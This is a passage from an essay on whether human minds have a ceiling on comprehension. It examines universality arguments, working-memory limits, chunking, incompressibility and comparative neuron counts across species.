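The second half of this dilemma is hasty. Rees suggested that human brains might be unable to grasp some explanations, not that the explanations don't exist. Nagel's imaginary species, with a permanent mental age of nine, can't understand Maxwell's equations, but electricity on their planet isn't supernatural. Deutsch's better objection is that such claims are arbitrary, since people could say of any subject that only a greater mind understands it. But these claims may still be true, even if they are useless to scientists.

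Deutsch distinguishes explaining something from computing it. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that explanation differs in principle even from prediction. He believes that humans are "universal explainers," minds that can explain anything explicable, and guesses that any true AI would be one too. But he admits that we have little explanation of how humans acquired this ability, and he only tentatively assumes that it arrived in a single jump. His claim about explanation is a conjecture, unlike his claim about hardware, which Turing's theorem supports.

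### Who understands a simulation?

In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky takes the opposite view to Egan. He thinks that some insights require a brain of sufficient size and design, that human brains are not the best possible for such insights, and that there is probably no best possible brain. He is willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve a Rubik's Cube, let alone understand a concept like parity.

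Parity is a good example of the difference between following steps and comprehending them. As a child, Yudkowsky spent months trying to solve a Rubik's Cube that was unsolvable because somebody had taken it apart and reassembled it wrongly. One way to make a cube unsolvable is to exchange two edge pieces and leave everything else in place. A quarter turn of any face cycles four corners and four edges, and each cycle is equivalent to three swaps. So after any number of turns, the number of corner swaps and the number of edge swaps are either both even or both odd. A cube with two edges exchanged needs one edge swap and no corner swaps, so no sequence of turns can solve it. Someone who understood parity would know to stop and why, whereas someone who had only memorized a list of moves would keep trying.

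In later comments on Egan's view, Yudkowsky argued that people could learn to carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine and still be unable to learn linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, a chimpanzee that never got bored or made mistakes could even simulate a human brain by hand. It could follow a table of 28 rules without knowing what the symbols were about, and so without understanding anything that the simulated human understood. People who simulated a greater mind would be in the same position.

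The philosopher John Searle published a closely related thought experiment, the Chinese Room, in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters by their shapes. People outside pass in questions and get back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding, because the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese. Many critics reply that the whole system, made up of the person, the instructions and the person's notes, does understand Chinese.

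The room is a problem for Egan whether Searle or his critics are right. Searle says nothing in the room understands Chinese, and his critics say the system does but the operator doesn't, so on either view the operator gains no comprehension by running the program. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes the same point about childhood, saying that as a kindergartner they could have learned to carry out any logical operation, but would have had no idea why anyone would want to and couldn't have worked out the rules again after forgetting them.

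Egan's defenders might answer that a human and a notebook together form an extended mind, which comprehends whatever the simulated mind does. But then a chimpanzee with a notebook would also be an extended mind, and chimpanzees would have no ceiling either. Egan's threshold, mastery of abstract reasoning, would no longer separate humans from chimpanzees. To keep the threshold, Egan needs a stricter test of comprehension, and simulating a mind by hand doesn't pass it.

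Egan imagines aliens telling us things, so he probably didn't have hand simulation in mind. People can learn from what others tell them, and a simulation might even help if the operator could question the simulated mind and study its answers. But the simulated mind would then be acting as a teacher, and no theorem guarantees that the operator would ever understand.

Deutsch largely avoids Yudkowsky's objection, because he doesn't treat computing as explaining. But this means Turing's theorem doesn't support his claim about explanation. As another commenter on the same forum post observes, if understanding is narrower than computation, we no longer have a strong reason to believe that humans can understand everything.

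### The cost of thinking by hand

Suppose that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, though estimates differ by several powers of ten. A person doing one operation a second would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to simulate one second of the brain's activity. A person working nonstop since the Big Bang would by now have simulated a little over seven minutes of thought. If all eight billion people alive could divide the work perfectly, each second of thought would still take them about 35 hours.

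The notebook would also have to be very large. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Writing down one number for each synapse, at a thousand numbers to a page, would fill 100 billion pages.

These figures don't refute Egan, because his claim is about what people could do with enough patience. But they show that being able to follow a greater mind's thinking "in principle" means little. Aaronson's slow motion sounds manageable because he is describing people who understand each scene as they watch it. To understand a greater mind's ideas in any useful sense, people would need concepts that compress an immense number of steps into a few. The theorem about simulation doesn't show whether such concepts exist or whether humans could learn them.

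### Finite memory and unequal minds

Another objection is that brains are not universal machines. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that only a machine with unlimited memory is universal. A device with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton, and it will fail to check whether the brackets balance in some sufficiently long line. This applies to both the brain and Egan's Amiga.

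People can add memory whenever they need it by writing things down, but this means the mind is universal only when extended by tools such as paper. Writing also doesn't solve every problem of memory. Paper can store a proof with a million steps, but to see why the result is true, a person has to hold enough of the proof in mind at once, and working memory is small.

The same commenter worries that we can't wipe our brains and reload them, so innate structures of the kind Chomsky describes might limit us forever. The universal machine supports the optimists' view here, because it can run every program even though its table of rules is completely fixed. This is another reason to doubt Fodor's inference that built-in structure closes some truths to us.

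People also differ enormously in what they master, which is a problem for the claim that they are all universal explainers. Patel asks Deutsch whether a "village idiot" could have created the theory of quantum computing. He cites a survey that placed 21% to 24% of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch agrees that brain damage can make such tasks impossible for someone, but he thinks a problem this common must lie in the mind's software. He compares these people to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. When some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

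Patel finds it suspicious that people with poor literacy would happen to make the same choices as less capable people. He adds that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly what we would expect from one person taking the test on two days. Skull size also correlates with IQ at about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores. Deutsch suggests that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that identical twins share. Patel replies that the trait would have to be clear enough for parents to respond to it reliably, even though researchers have never identified it.

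Patel better explains why scores differ, but different scores don't prove different ceilings, since people with lower scores might only need more time. Deutsch also notes that software can be genetic and still be changeable. The main weakness of Deutsch's position is that it fits any outcome. He can treat someone learning quantum computing as confirmation that people are universal, and if someone else never learns it, he can say that person didn't want it enough or wasn't ready. The mysterians' general claim is hard to test for a similar reason.

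Deutsch's view of apes creates a deeper problem for his argument. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired its neurons in intricate detail. If so, apes' software stops them from understanding quantum mechanics. That is still a ceiling, because no amount of teaching would get them past it. Humans could have a ceiling of the same kind. Our brains might be able to run a greater mind's program, given enough extra memory, while we had no way of acquiring that program by learning. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike apes, can create whatever new ideas they need, but that is the claim the two camps disagree about.

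### Whether generality is all-or-nothing

The optimists' case would be stronger if a mind either had general intelligence or lacked it, with nothing in between. Thane Ruthenis argues for this view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay about why AI might suddenly become dangerous. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing completeness, which a system either has or doesn't have.

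Ruthenis's argument starts from people's ability to think in abstractions. A chess player thinks about a strategy instead of individual moves, and an economist thinks about a market instead of individual traders. Abstractions often follow different rules from their parts. The rules of storytelling, for instance, have little to do with the rules of grammar, but people learn both. Ruthenis infers that humans can model any mathematical object. If everything in the world can be described mathematically, then humans can comprehend any system, and the limits of their memory are only quantitative.

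Ruthenis also argues that any capable mind would need the same ability. A mind is always smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to simplify. Since it can't know what the next level of abstraction will be like, it has to be able to model anything.

This second argument seems to require too much, since a mind that could model most of what it met would do well even if it could never model some things. The first argument relies on the inference from "humans can represent it" to "humans can comprehend it," which the simulating chimpanzee makes doubtful. It also assumes that the world can always be simplified, but some systems may be impossible to predict without working through every step.

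Patel raises a different objection in his conversation with Deutsch. A cat may work out that it can open a door by jumping onto the handle, without having seen another cat do it. If that is a limited form of creativity, human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch replies that cats inherit sophisticated programs that can handle situations they have never met before, but that they lack what it takes to tell a story or form an explanation.

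Ruthenis concedes that a mind might have a general component that it rarely uses, that has little computing power, or that instincts often override. Such a mind would behave almost exactly like one with no general component, and Ruthenis admits that, for AI systems short of superintelligence, it is very hard to tell the two apart from the outside. This weakens the all-or-nothing view more than the cat does. If the two are that hard to distinguish, a sharp threshold would look much the same as a gradual increase, which would leave room for minds that understand more than we can.

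If generality is what makes civilization possible, the first species to reach it would build cities soon afterward. It would then be no coincidence that a species starts building cities at the highest possible level of generality. Even so, a threshold for generality doesn't have to be a maximum for comprehension. Yudkowsky, whom Ruthenis counts among those who expect a sharp jump in AI abilities, thinks that greater minds will always have insights that lesser ones can't.

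### Whether language and mathematics are too narrow

Wolpert doubts that our tools for abstract reasoning are as general as the optimists think. All human mathematics and language consist of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Wolpert finds it suspicious that our language can express formal logic, and therefore the laws of physics, though some writers consider this lucky. People developed language for purposes such as boasting around a campfire after a hunt, and it would be a strange coincidence if it could also express everything about reality. An ant that could describe the world only in terms of pheromone trails might be just as impressed by how well those terms captured everything it knew.

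Wolpert gives the example of the paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't conceive of a question, let alone answer one. He asks whether there are other concepts, as basic as questions and answers, that humans can't conceive of. This avoids Dennett's objection that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons. If such concepts exist, we aren't baffled by them either, because we have never noticed that they are missing.

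But finite strings of symbols are less restrictive than pheromone trails. Mathematicians use symbols to prove theorems about infinite sets and spaces with any number of dimensions. Wolpert replies that such strings only refer to things we can't hold directly in our minds. That may be so, but a person who can't hold a tesseract directly in mind can still work out that it has 32 edges and understand why.

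A reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued against the idea that different thinkers could have completely different conceptual schemes. On this view, if aliens think, we could translate their thoughts, given enough time. But Davidson's argument is about what we could recognize as thought, and a paramecium doesn't recognize anything we do as thought.

Wolpert acknowledges that his essay is a finite string of symbols, so by his own argument it may have left out something that would undermine it. He answers that the mere possibility of a hidden problem is not a good reason to reject an argument. Mathematicians still trust their proofs, even though Kurt Gödel showed that no sufficiently powerful system of axioms can prove its own consistency. This standard is reasonable, but by the same standard, the mere possibility of inconceivable concepts isn't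 a good reason to think they exist. Wolpert's case therefore still depends on his comparison between humans and other species.

### What no computing mind can do

Even a universal machine can't solve every problem. Suppose someone wrote a program H that could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. They could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong and no such program can exist. Computer scientists call H's task the halting problem, and they call problems that no program can solve in every case undecidable.

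Wolpert describes hypothetical machines with an "oracle" that instantly answers whether any given Turing machine will halt. These machines could solve problems that no Turing machine can. But they would have their own halting problem, which only a machine with a stronger oracle could solve, and so on. If minds like this existed, humans would have a ceiling on what they can compute as well as on what they can comprehend. Wolpert mentions proposals for getting past Turing's limits, including computers on rockets traveling near the speed of light. Nobody has built such a machine, and nobody ever will if the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is true.

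He also describes oracles that only make difficult problems quicker to solve. A mind without such an oracle could still solve the same problems by working for much longer, so its limit would be soft.

Gödel's work suggests a similar hierarchy, in which a stronger set of axioms can prove statements that a weaker set can't. Wolpert imagines aliens who reason in stronger systems than ours. But people can adopt a stronger set of axioms as soon as someone writes it down, although they may have no proof that it is free of contradictions.

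If the principle is true, the argument from universality shows that no mind could carry out a calculation that a person with enough time and paper could not. Greater minds could still have better programs, and the argument doesn't guarantee that people could learn to think in the same way.

It also follows that every mind that works by computation faces the same undecidable problems. The Busy Beaver numbers, which Yudkowsky discusses, are an example. The nth number is the most steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states can take before stopping, when started on a blank tape. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that the fifth is 47,176,870, and the sixth is greater than 10²⁸⁷⁹. A method for finding all of these numbers would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because any n-state machine still running after the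 nth number of steps would never stop. That problem is also undecidable, so there is no such method.

A greater mind might find more Busy Beaver numbers than humans ever will, but it would also lack a general method for finding them. In McGinn's terms, this limit is an absolute closure rather than a relative one, so it is not evidence of a ceiling specific to humans.

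## How memory capacity limits which ideas can be grasped

A mind that can hold only three items at once can't notice the repetition in the sequence ABAB, because the repetition spans four items. A mind that can hold four can notice it, and can also notice that ABBA, CDDC and EFFE all follow the same rule. A small difference in memory capacity can therefore change which patterns a mind is able to recognize.

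A creature that remembers only the last letter could still predict ABAB perfectly by learning that B follows A and A follows B, without any notion of a repeating pair. This method fails on ABBAABBA, where A sometimes comes before B and sometimes before another A. Too little memory can therefore prevent comprehension without preventing prediction, and on slightly harder patterns it prevents both.

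Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that evolution gave humans more information capacity than other primates. They define this general resource as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They link it to the number of neurons in the cortex and say that having more of it improves memory, attention and learning together. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon says Darwin was right that humans differ from other primates in degree, but that these "differences in degree lead to differences in the kind."

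The theory makes three predictions:

1. Other animals should partly succeed at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human ability.
2. Humans should do better than other animals on basic tests of memory and learning, even when the tests involve only a few items.
3. Small increases in capacity should sometimes produce abilities that were absent before.

### What other species can and can't do

A study of imitation supports the first prediction. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned to open a puzzle box by watching others, as long as the solution had one or two stages. Only the children, aged three and four, learned the three-stage solution. If the apes and monkeys lacked the ability to imitate, they should have failed to learn the one-stage solution too.

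Another study compared a bonobo with a child. From the age of three months, both learned to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Researchers then tested them for nine months, starting when they were about two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. Yet the bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water," so he understood something about word order. He had particular trouble with long requests and with requests that joined two objects, such as a request to give someone both peas and sweet potatoes.

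For the second prediction, Cantlon and Piantadosi collect results from many simple tasks:

| Task | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd one out of three objects (trials needed to reach 90% accuracy) | 203 at ages 3 to 5; 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208; monkeys 3,508 |
| Telling sequences apart (trials needed to reach 90% accuracy) | 30 | Macaques 400 |
| Tapping locations in a remembered order (longest sequence handled better than chance) | 6 | Baboons 3 to 4 |
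| Finding matching pairs of face-down cards (cards tracked) | 12 | Chimpanzees and macaques fewer than 4 |

Cats and raccoons were still guessing at the first task after 4,800 trials. These tasks use arbitrary objects and have little to do with language or social life, so a special faculty for either would not explain the differences.

One result from chimpanzees fits less well. They practiced for a year on a touchscreen task in which numerals flashed up and they had to touch the numerals' locations in order. When the numerals appeared for less than a second, the chimpanzees generally performed within the human range with five numerals. With six, they scored 65% and humans scored 80%. If a chimpanzee can hold five items in memory about as well as a person, limited memory capacity can't be the only reason it never learns algebra.

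Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that capacity also includes how fast a mind learns and how long its memories last. On one test, monkeys' memories faded about three times as fast as humans'. But this broader definition makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any human advantage to some aspect of capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

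### Why a little more memory can reveal new patterns

Some of the evidence for the third prediction comes from child development. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite estimates that children can represent one relation at age 1, two at age 2, three at age 5 and four at age 11. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" requires a child to keep four things in mind. The ages are rough, since they also suggest that children begin to handle rules with four items between ages 3 and 5.

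They also used a computer model that finds patterns by writing short programs. Given "abbabbabb," the model can pair b with b, put an a in front, and repeat the result three times. A program counts as a pattern only if it is shorter than the sequence it produces, because otherwise the learner might as well memorize the sequence. Sequences of fewer than four or five items generally had no shorter program, so even an ideal learner with so little memory would find hardly any patterns. But the exact number depends on which operations the modelers build in, so the model doesn't show that four is special for every possible mind.

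One theorem shows that a machine with a fixed amount of memory, like the automaton that fails to match brackets in long lines, can recognize only simple patterns that computer scientists call regular. A second theorem extends this limit to machines whose memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of the input. For an input of a billion symbols, log(log n) is about 5 (using logarithms to base 2), so machines can begin to recognize other kinds of pattern with very little memory.

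The other result, the space hierarchy theorem, shows that machines with sufficiently more memory for inputs of a given length can solve problems that machines with less memory can't. This hierarchy has no highest level. Aaronson and Egan could describe a highest level only because they assumed unlimited time and memory.

Neither theorem applies directly to brains, because both are about how a machine's memory grows as its inputs get longer, and a memory with three or four places has a fixed size. Strictly speaking, a machine with either memory can recognize only regular patterns. The theorems show that more memory can bring new abilities, but not that it did so in human evolution.

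### Whether one special faculty made the difference

The rival view is that humans have a particular faculty that other animals lack. Cantlon and Piantadosi call such theories "silver bullets." One candidate is recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same kind, as "Mary thinks that it is raining" contains "It is raining." Another is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds the ability to detect people who cheat in social exchanges.

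Recursion may be the most plausible explanation for why humans say an endless variety of things while apes still produce very short utterances after years of language training. Someone who can join two elements and then treat the result as a single element can build structures of any size.

Cantlon and Piantadosi object that a faculty for grammar wouldn't explain why humans are better at making tools, and that supporters of different explanations can't all be right about which ability was decisive. They also point out that people struggle with recursion when it strains their memory, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed," and that theory of mind appears gradually as children's general abilities improve. In one study of children aged 3 to 5, the number of relations a child could handle accounted for 80% of the age-related variation in scores on tests of understanding that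 other people can have false beliefs.

The general theory better explains the wide range of human advantages, but the evidence doesn't rule out that some special faculty also contributes. A small advantage in recursion and a large one in memory could reinforce each other.

The answer would affect the dispute about ceilings. If humans crossed a line by acquiring recursion, they might already have everything that comprehension requires, as the threshold claim implies, though they might also lack some further faculty that they can't imagine. But if humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in capacity, there is no obvious reason why human capacity should be enough to comprehend everything. Cantlon and Piantadosi think that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. They don't claim that capacity explains differences among people.

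### How much people can hold at once

Working memory is the small amount of information that a mind can hold and manipulate at once. Miller (1956) made its limits famous in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* and measured it in chunks, which are groups of items that a person has learned to treat as a unit. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to most Americans but three to someone who has never heard of the FBI.

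In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) revised the estimate to about four chunks. People can often repeat longer lists, but they may do so by silently rehearsing or grouping items as they go. When people have to keep saying "the," which prevents rehearsal, they remember only about three units, whether single words or pairs of words they have learned to associate. A later article, *The Magical Mystery Four*, gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

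Psychologists still disagree about what causes the limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a widely shared view that people have limited attention for keeping chunks active, and an alternative in which separate stores have their own limits. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word. As the lists got longer, people increasingly confused the correct word with others on the list but rarely chose a word that had not been there, so they remembered the words but not which word went where. If Oberauer is right, the limit matters especially for comprehension, because understanding why something is true usually means keeping track of how its parts are related.

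The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this more directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, but more strongly when the cakes are chocolate. If the size of chocolate's effect on that preference also depends on whether the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way.

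Thirty academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting this kind of data, had to choose the correct description of each of a series of graphs showing fictitious results. Their accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell too, according to the University of Queensland (2005). Halford's team concluded that a person can process at most about four variables together.

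Lack of expertise is not a good explanation for these failures. But the researchers chose interactions because they are hard to break into smaller tasks, and people normally break up a problem that is too big for them. The experiment therefore measures how much people can process at once, and is much weaker evidence of what they could understand if they could work in stages.

### How chunking gets around the limit

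A chunk can contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, give the example of strokes that make up letters, which make up words, phrases and finally paragraphs. Mathematical definitions work in the same way. Here are three steps, each of which relies on the ones before it:

1. One whole number *divides* another if multiplying the first by some whole number gives the second. So 3 divides 12.
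2. A *prime* is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide.
3. Every whole number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. (If it isn't prime itself, split it into smaller factors, and keep going until the factors are prime.)

These are enough to show why the primes never run out. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1. For example, the list 2, 3, 5 gives 31. So no prime on the list divides the result. But by step 3 some prime does, so the list must have left one out.

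Someone who has learned the three steps needs to hold only about four chunks in mind to follow this argument: the list, the number made from it, the remainder of 1 and the prime divisor. A reader who had to replace "prime" and "divides" with their full definitions each time would soon lose track. Learning the definitions lets the argument fit in working memory, even though the capacity of working memory stays the same.

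Chunking is powerful because each layer multiplies the number of items a chunk can stand for. If each chunk stands for k chunks on the layer below, a chunk after d layers stands for kᵈ basic items. With k = 4, a chunk covers more than a million items after 10 layers. With k = 2, that takes 20 layers, and with k = 1, the number never grows. This is the optimists' best answer to the argument from memory, because a mind that can join even two chunks could eventually build very large structures, though a mind with more memory would need fewer layers.

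Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, found this kind of layering in MathLib, a library of more than 460,000 definitions and theorems that computers can check. They compared each entry's written length with its length after repeatedly replacing terms with their definitions until only basic terms remained. Entries typically contained about 50 to 120 words and symbols, whether near the bottom of the library or hundreds of layers up. But the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest entry expanded to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms.

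That number is much larger than what a mathematician would have to learn, because expanding an entry repeats the same definitions many times. MathLib is also a biased sample, because it contains mathematics that humans have understood. Aksenov and colleagues think that human mathematics is a vanishingly small part of the mathematics that follows from the axioms, and that most of the rest can't be compressed like this.

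The five-way interactions that were too hard for Halford's participants can be worked out step by step. If each of the five variables has two values, there are 32 averages to compare. Subtracting them in pairs gives 16 differences, such as how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones in each case. Subtracting those in pairs gives 8 two-way interactions, then 4 three-way, 2 four-way and finally 1 five-way interaction. A person with a pencil could do all 31 subtractions without handling more than two numbers at once. They could also explain what the results of each step measure, although they might have no intuitive grasp of the final one. In Boudry and colleagues' terms, they would have representational access without imaginative understanding.

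### Descriptions with no shorter form

Chunking works only if there is structure to exploit. Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* explains one measure of structure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern. A million letters that alternate between A and B have low complexity, because a program can print "AB" 500,000 times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

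At least one sequence of n bits cannot be produced by a program shorter than n bits, because there are 2ⁿ such sequences but only 2ⁿ − 1 possible shorter programs, and each program produces at most one sequence. By the same reasoning, fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

This doesn't yet show that humans have a ceiling on comprehension. A mind with an enormous memory could memorize a million coin tosses more easily than a person could, but it would comprehend them no better, because the order of heads and tails follows no rule that would shorten the list.

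Some true statements are similarly hard for every mind to prove. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of a complicated logical formula that no combination of true and false values can satisfy. Mathematicians believe that proving this for a typical formula takes an exponentially long proof, because the proof essentially has to check every combination. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Each added variable doubles the work, so a mind a billion times faster than ours could handle only about 30 more variables in the same time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI agents face the same limit and, like humans, will have to look for mathematics that can be compressed.

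A better candidate for a human ceiling is a theory that is much shorter than the facts it explains but still far too long for a person to take in. Suppose the shortest adequate theory of some subject had a billion symbols and explained a million times as much data. It would be a genuine explanation, but reading it once at one symbol a second would take about 32 years. New definitions couldn't shorten it substantially, because it would already be the shortest adequate theory. People could study it one part at a time, but a mind with enough memory to hold all of it might see how the parts fit together.

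Nobody knows whether any subject is like this. *Complexity and Intelligence* suggests that the laws of physics might take only about 500 bits to write down, so a short program could produce the whole universe. Describing Earth alone would take far more bits, because the program would also have to specify which planet to describe. Very long theories might therefore be more likely in subjects that depend on the details of Earth's history, such as ecology, than in fundamental physics.

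People also can't always tell whether a subject is of this kind. The digits of π look patternless, yet a short program can produce them all. No general method can find the shortest program for every pattern, so when people fail to simplify something, they may just have missed the right idea.

### Whether a finite mind can understand a larger one

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that the number of possible states of a human mind is enough to set a ceiling on what it can comprehend. That number is finite, and other possible minds have far more states. He appeals to the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A human mind doesn't have enough states to assign a different one to every state of a larger mind, so he concludes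 that humans could never fully understand such a mind.

The mathematics is correct, but understanding something doesn't require a separate mental state for each state that thing can be in. An odometer with a quadrillion dials would have more possible readings than a brain has states, even if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stored five bits. Yet anyone can understand how it works. When a dial passes 9, it returns to 0 and moves the next dial forward by one. With enough time, a person who knows this rule could work out what follows any reading.

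Yampolskiy could reply that a superintelligent mind would be much less regular than an odometer. It probably would be, but then his argument depends on the mind lacking a short description rather than on its number of states. Nor is a mind more capable just because its shortest description is longer. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that adding random bits to a mind would increase its Kolmogorov complexity without making it better at mathematics.

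Yampolskiy also argues that, because some information can't be compressed without loss, some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. For example, an AI might use 100 facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. If it gives all 100 facts and the strength of every connection in its network, the explanation is exact but useless. If it gives only the two most important facts, people can follow the explanation, but it leaves out 98 others that affected the decision.

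Some information can't be compressed, which is a more serious problem. But that doesn't mean any particular decision can't be, and a network that has learned real regularities should be at least partly compressible. Yampolskiy also demands complete accuracy, but comprehension can be partial. An explanation that covered the 20 most important facts and predicted nearly all of the AI's decisions would provide a good deal of understanding.

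Understanding a mind also differs from understanding what it knows. In one of Yampolskiy's examples, a superintelligent chess program sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A strong player could understand why the sacrifice works without knowing the program's internal states. The human-ceiling claim is about whether people can understand every explanation of this kind, and counting the explainer's states doesn't settle that. Yampolskiy concedes that people might in theory follow a superintelligence if they had infinite time, so even on his account the limit is largely practical.

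### What people can learn in sequence

The experiments on working memory show a fairly definite limit of around four chunks that people can hold in mind at once without external aids. They don't establish a similar limit on what people can learn step by step, which depends on whether an idea has intermediate steps that make sense by themselves and whether people can remember each step long enough to build on it.

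A mind that can't grasp an idea all at once may still be able to grasp it with the help of symbols. Chimpanzees often fail tasks in which they have to notice that two pairs of objects are related in the same way, but those that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" can do much better. A token turns a relation into a single item, so the chimpanzee can compare two items instead of two relations.

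Still, symbols helped apes only to a limited extent. After more than four years of language training, their average utterance was about 1.6 words long. Humans have got further with chunking, but the optimists are right only if it never fails. An idea would be permanently out of reach if people could make sense of its parts only by holding more of them in mind at once than working memory allows, and if no definition or notation could combine those parts. Nobody has identified such an idea, although humans would have great difficulty recognizing one.

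## What brain growth across species suggests

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a mind's capacity for information determines what it can comprehend, but brain size alone seems to be a poor measure of that capacity. A sperm whale's brain weighs almost 8 kilograms, more than five times as much as a person's, yet whales show no sign of working out why anything happens. Biologists have spent more than a century looking for a better measure. The measure they choose affects how unusual the human brain looks and how much we can infer from its growth about a ceiling on comprehension.

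### Three ways to compare brains

Brain mass is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is well over 100 times as heavy as a mouse's, but cows aren't any smarter. A larger body gives the brain more routine work, with more muscle fibers to control and more signals from the skin and eyes to process.

The encephalization quotient (EQ) is meant to correct for body size. Among mammals, brain mass rises with roughly the ¾ power of body mass. A muskrat's body is about 16 times as heavy as a mouse's, and its brain is about 8 times as heavy, as the rule predicts (16^¾ = 8). A species' EQ is its actual brain mass divided by the mass this rule predicts. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, by the science writer Douglas Fox, gives EQs of 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins, up to 4.8 for monkeys and 0.5 for oxen.

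EQ ranks humans first but puts some other animals in the wrong order. Capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than the great apes, which outperform them cognitively and behave more flexibly. EQ also depends on the comparison group. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, humans have an EQ of about seven relative to other mammals but only three relative to other primates. A heavier body also lowers EQ, even if the brain is unchanged. If everyone doubled in weight, the human EQ would fall from 7.5 to about 4.5, below a dolphin's.

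The third measure is the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that does much of the work of planning and reasoning. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators grind brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, count them in small samples and multiply up. Here are some of the results:

| Species | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
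|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6 to 7 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion in *The elephant brain in numbers*, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The researchers suggest that the extra neurons there handle the trunk and the very low-pitched sounds elephants use to communicate. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had about a third as many neurons.

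*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) found that a minke whale had barely more cortical neurons than a baboon, although the whale's brain was about 18 times as heavy. In most groups of mammals, species with larger brains have larger neurons that sit farther apart, but in primates, neurons are hardly any larger in species with larger brains.

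The number of cortical neurons rises with about the 0.6 power of brain mass in whales and their hoofed relatives, and with about the 0.93 power in primates. Doubling brain mass therefore adds only 52% more cortical neurons in a whale, compared with 91% in a primate. If this relationship in whales held for brains far larger than any real animal's, a whale would need a brain of about 48 kilograms to have as many cortical neurons as a human.

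Not everyone accepts these counts. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated that pilot whales have 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice as many as humans, and concluded that the number of neurons can't explain why humans outthink whales. The estimate was based on about 200 neurons per animal, counted in tiny frames on thin slices of tissue. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues reply that this is far too few for a large brain in which some regions are much denser than others. An earlier study that sampled a minke whale's cortex in a similar way estimated 12.8 billion neurons, four times the new figure.

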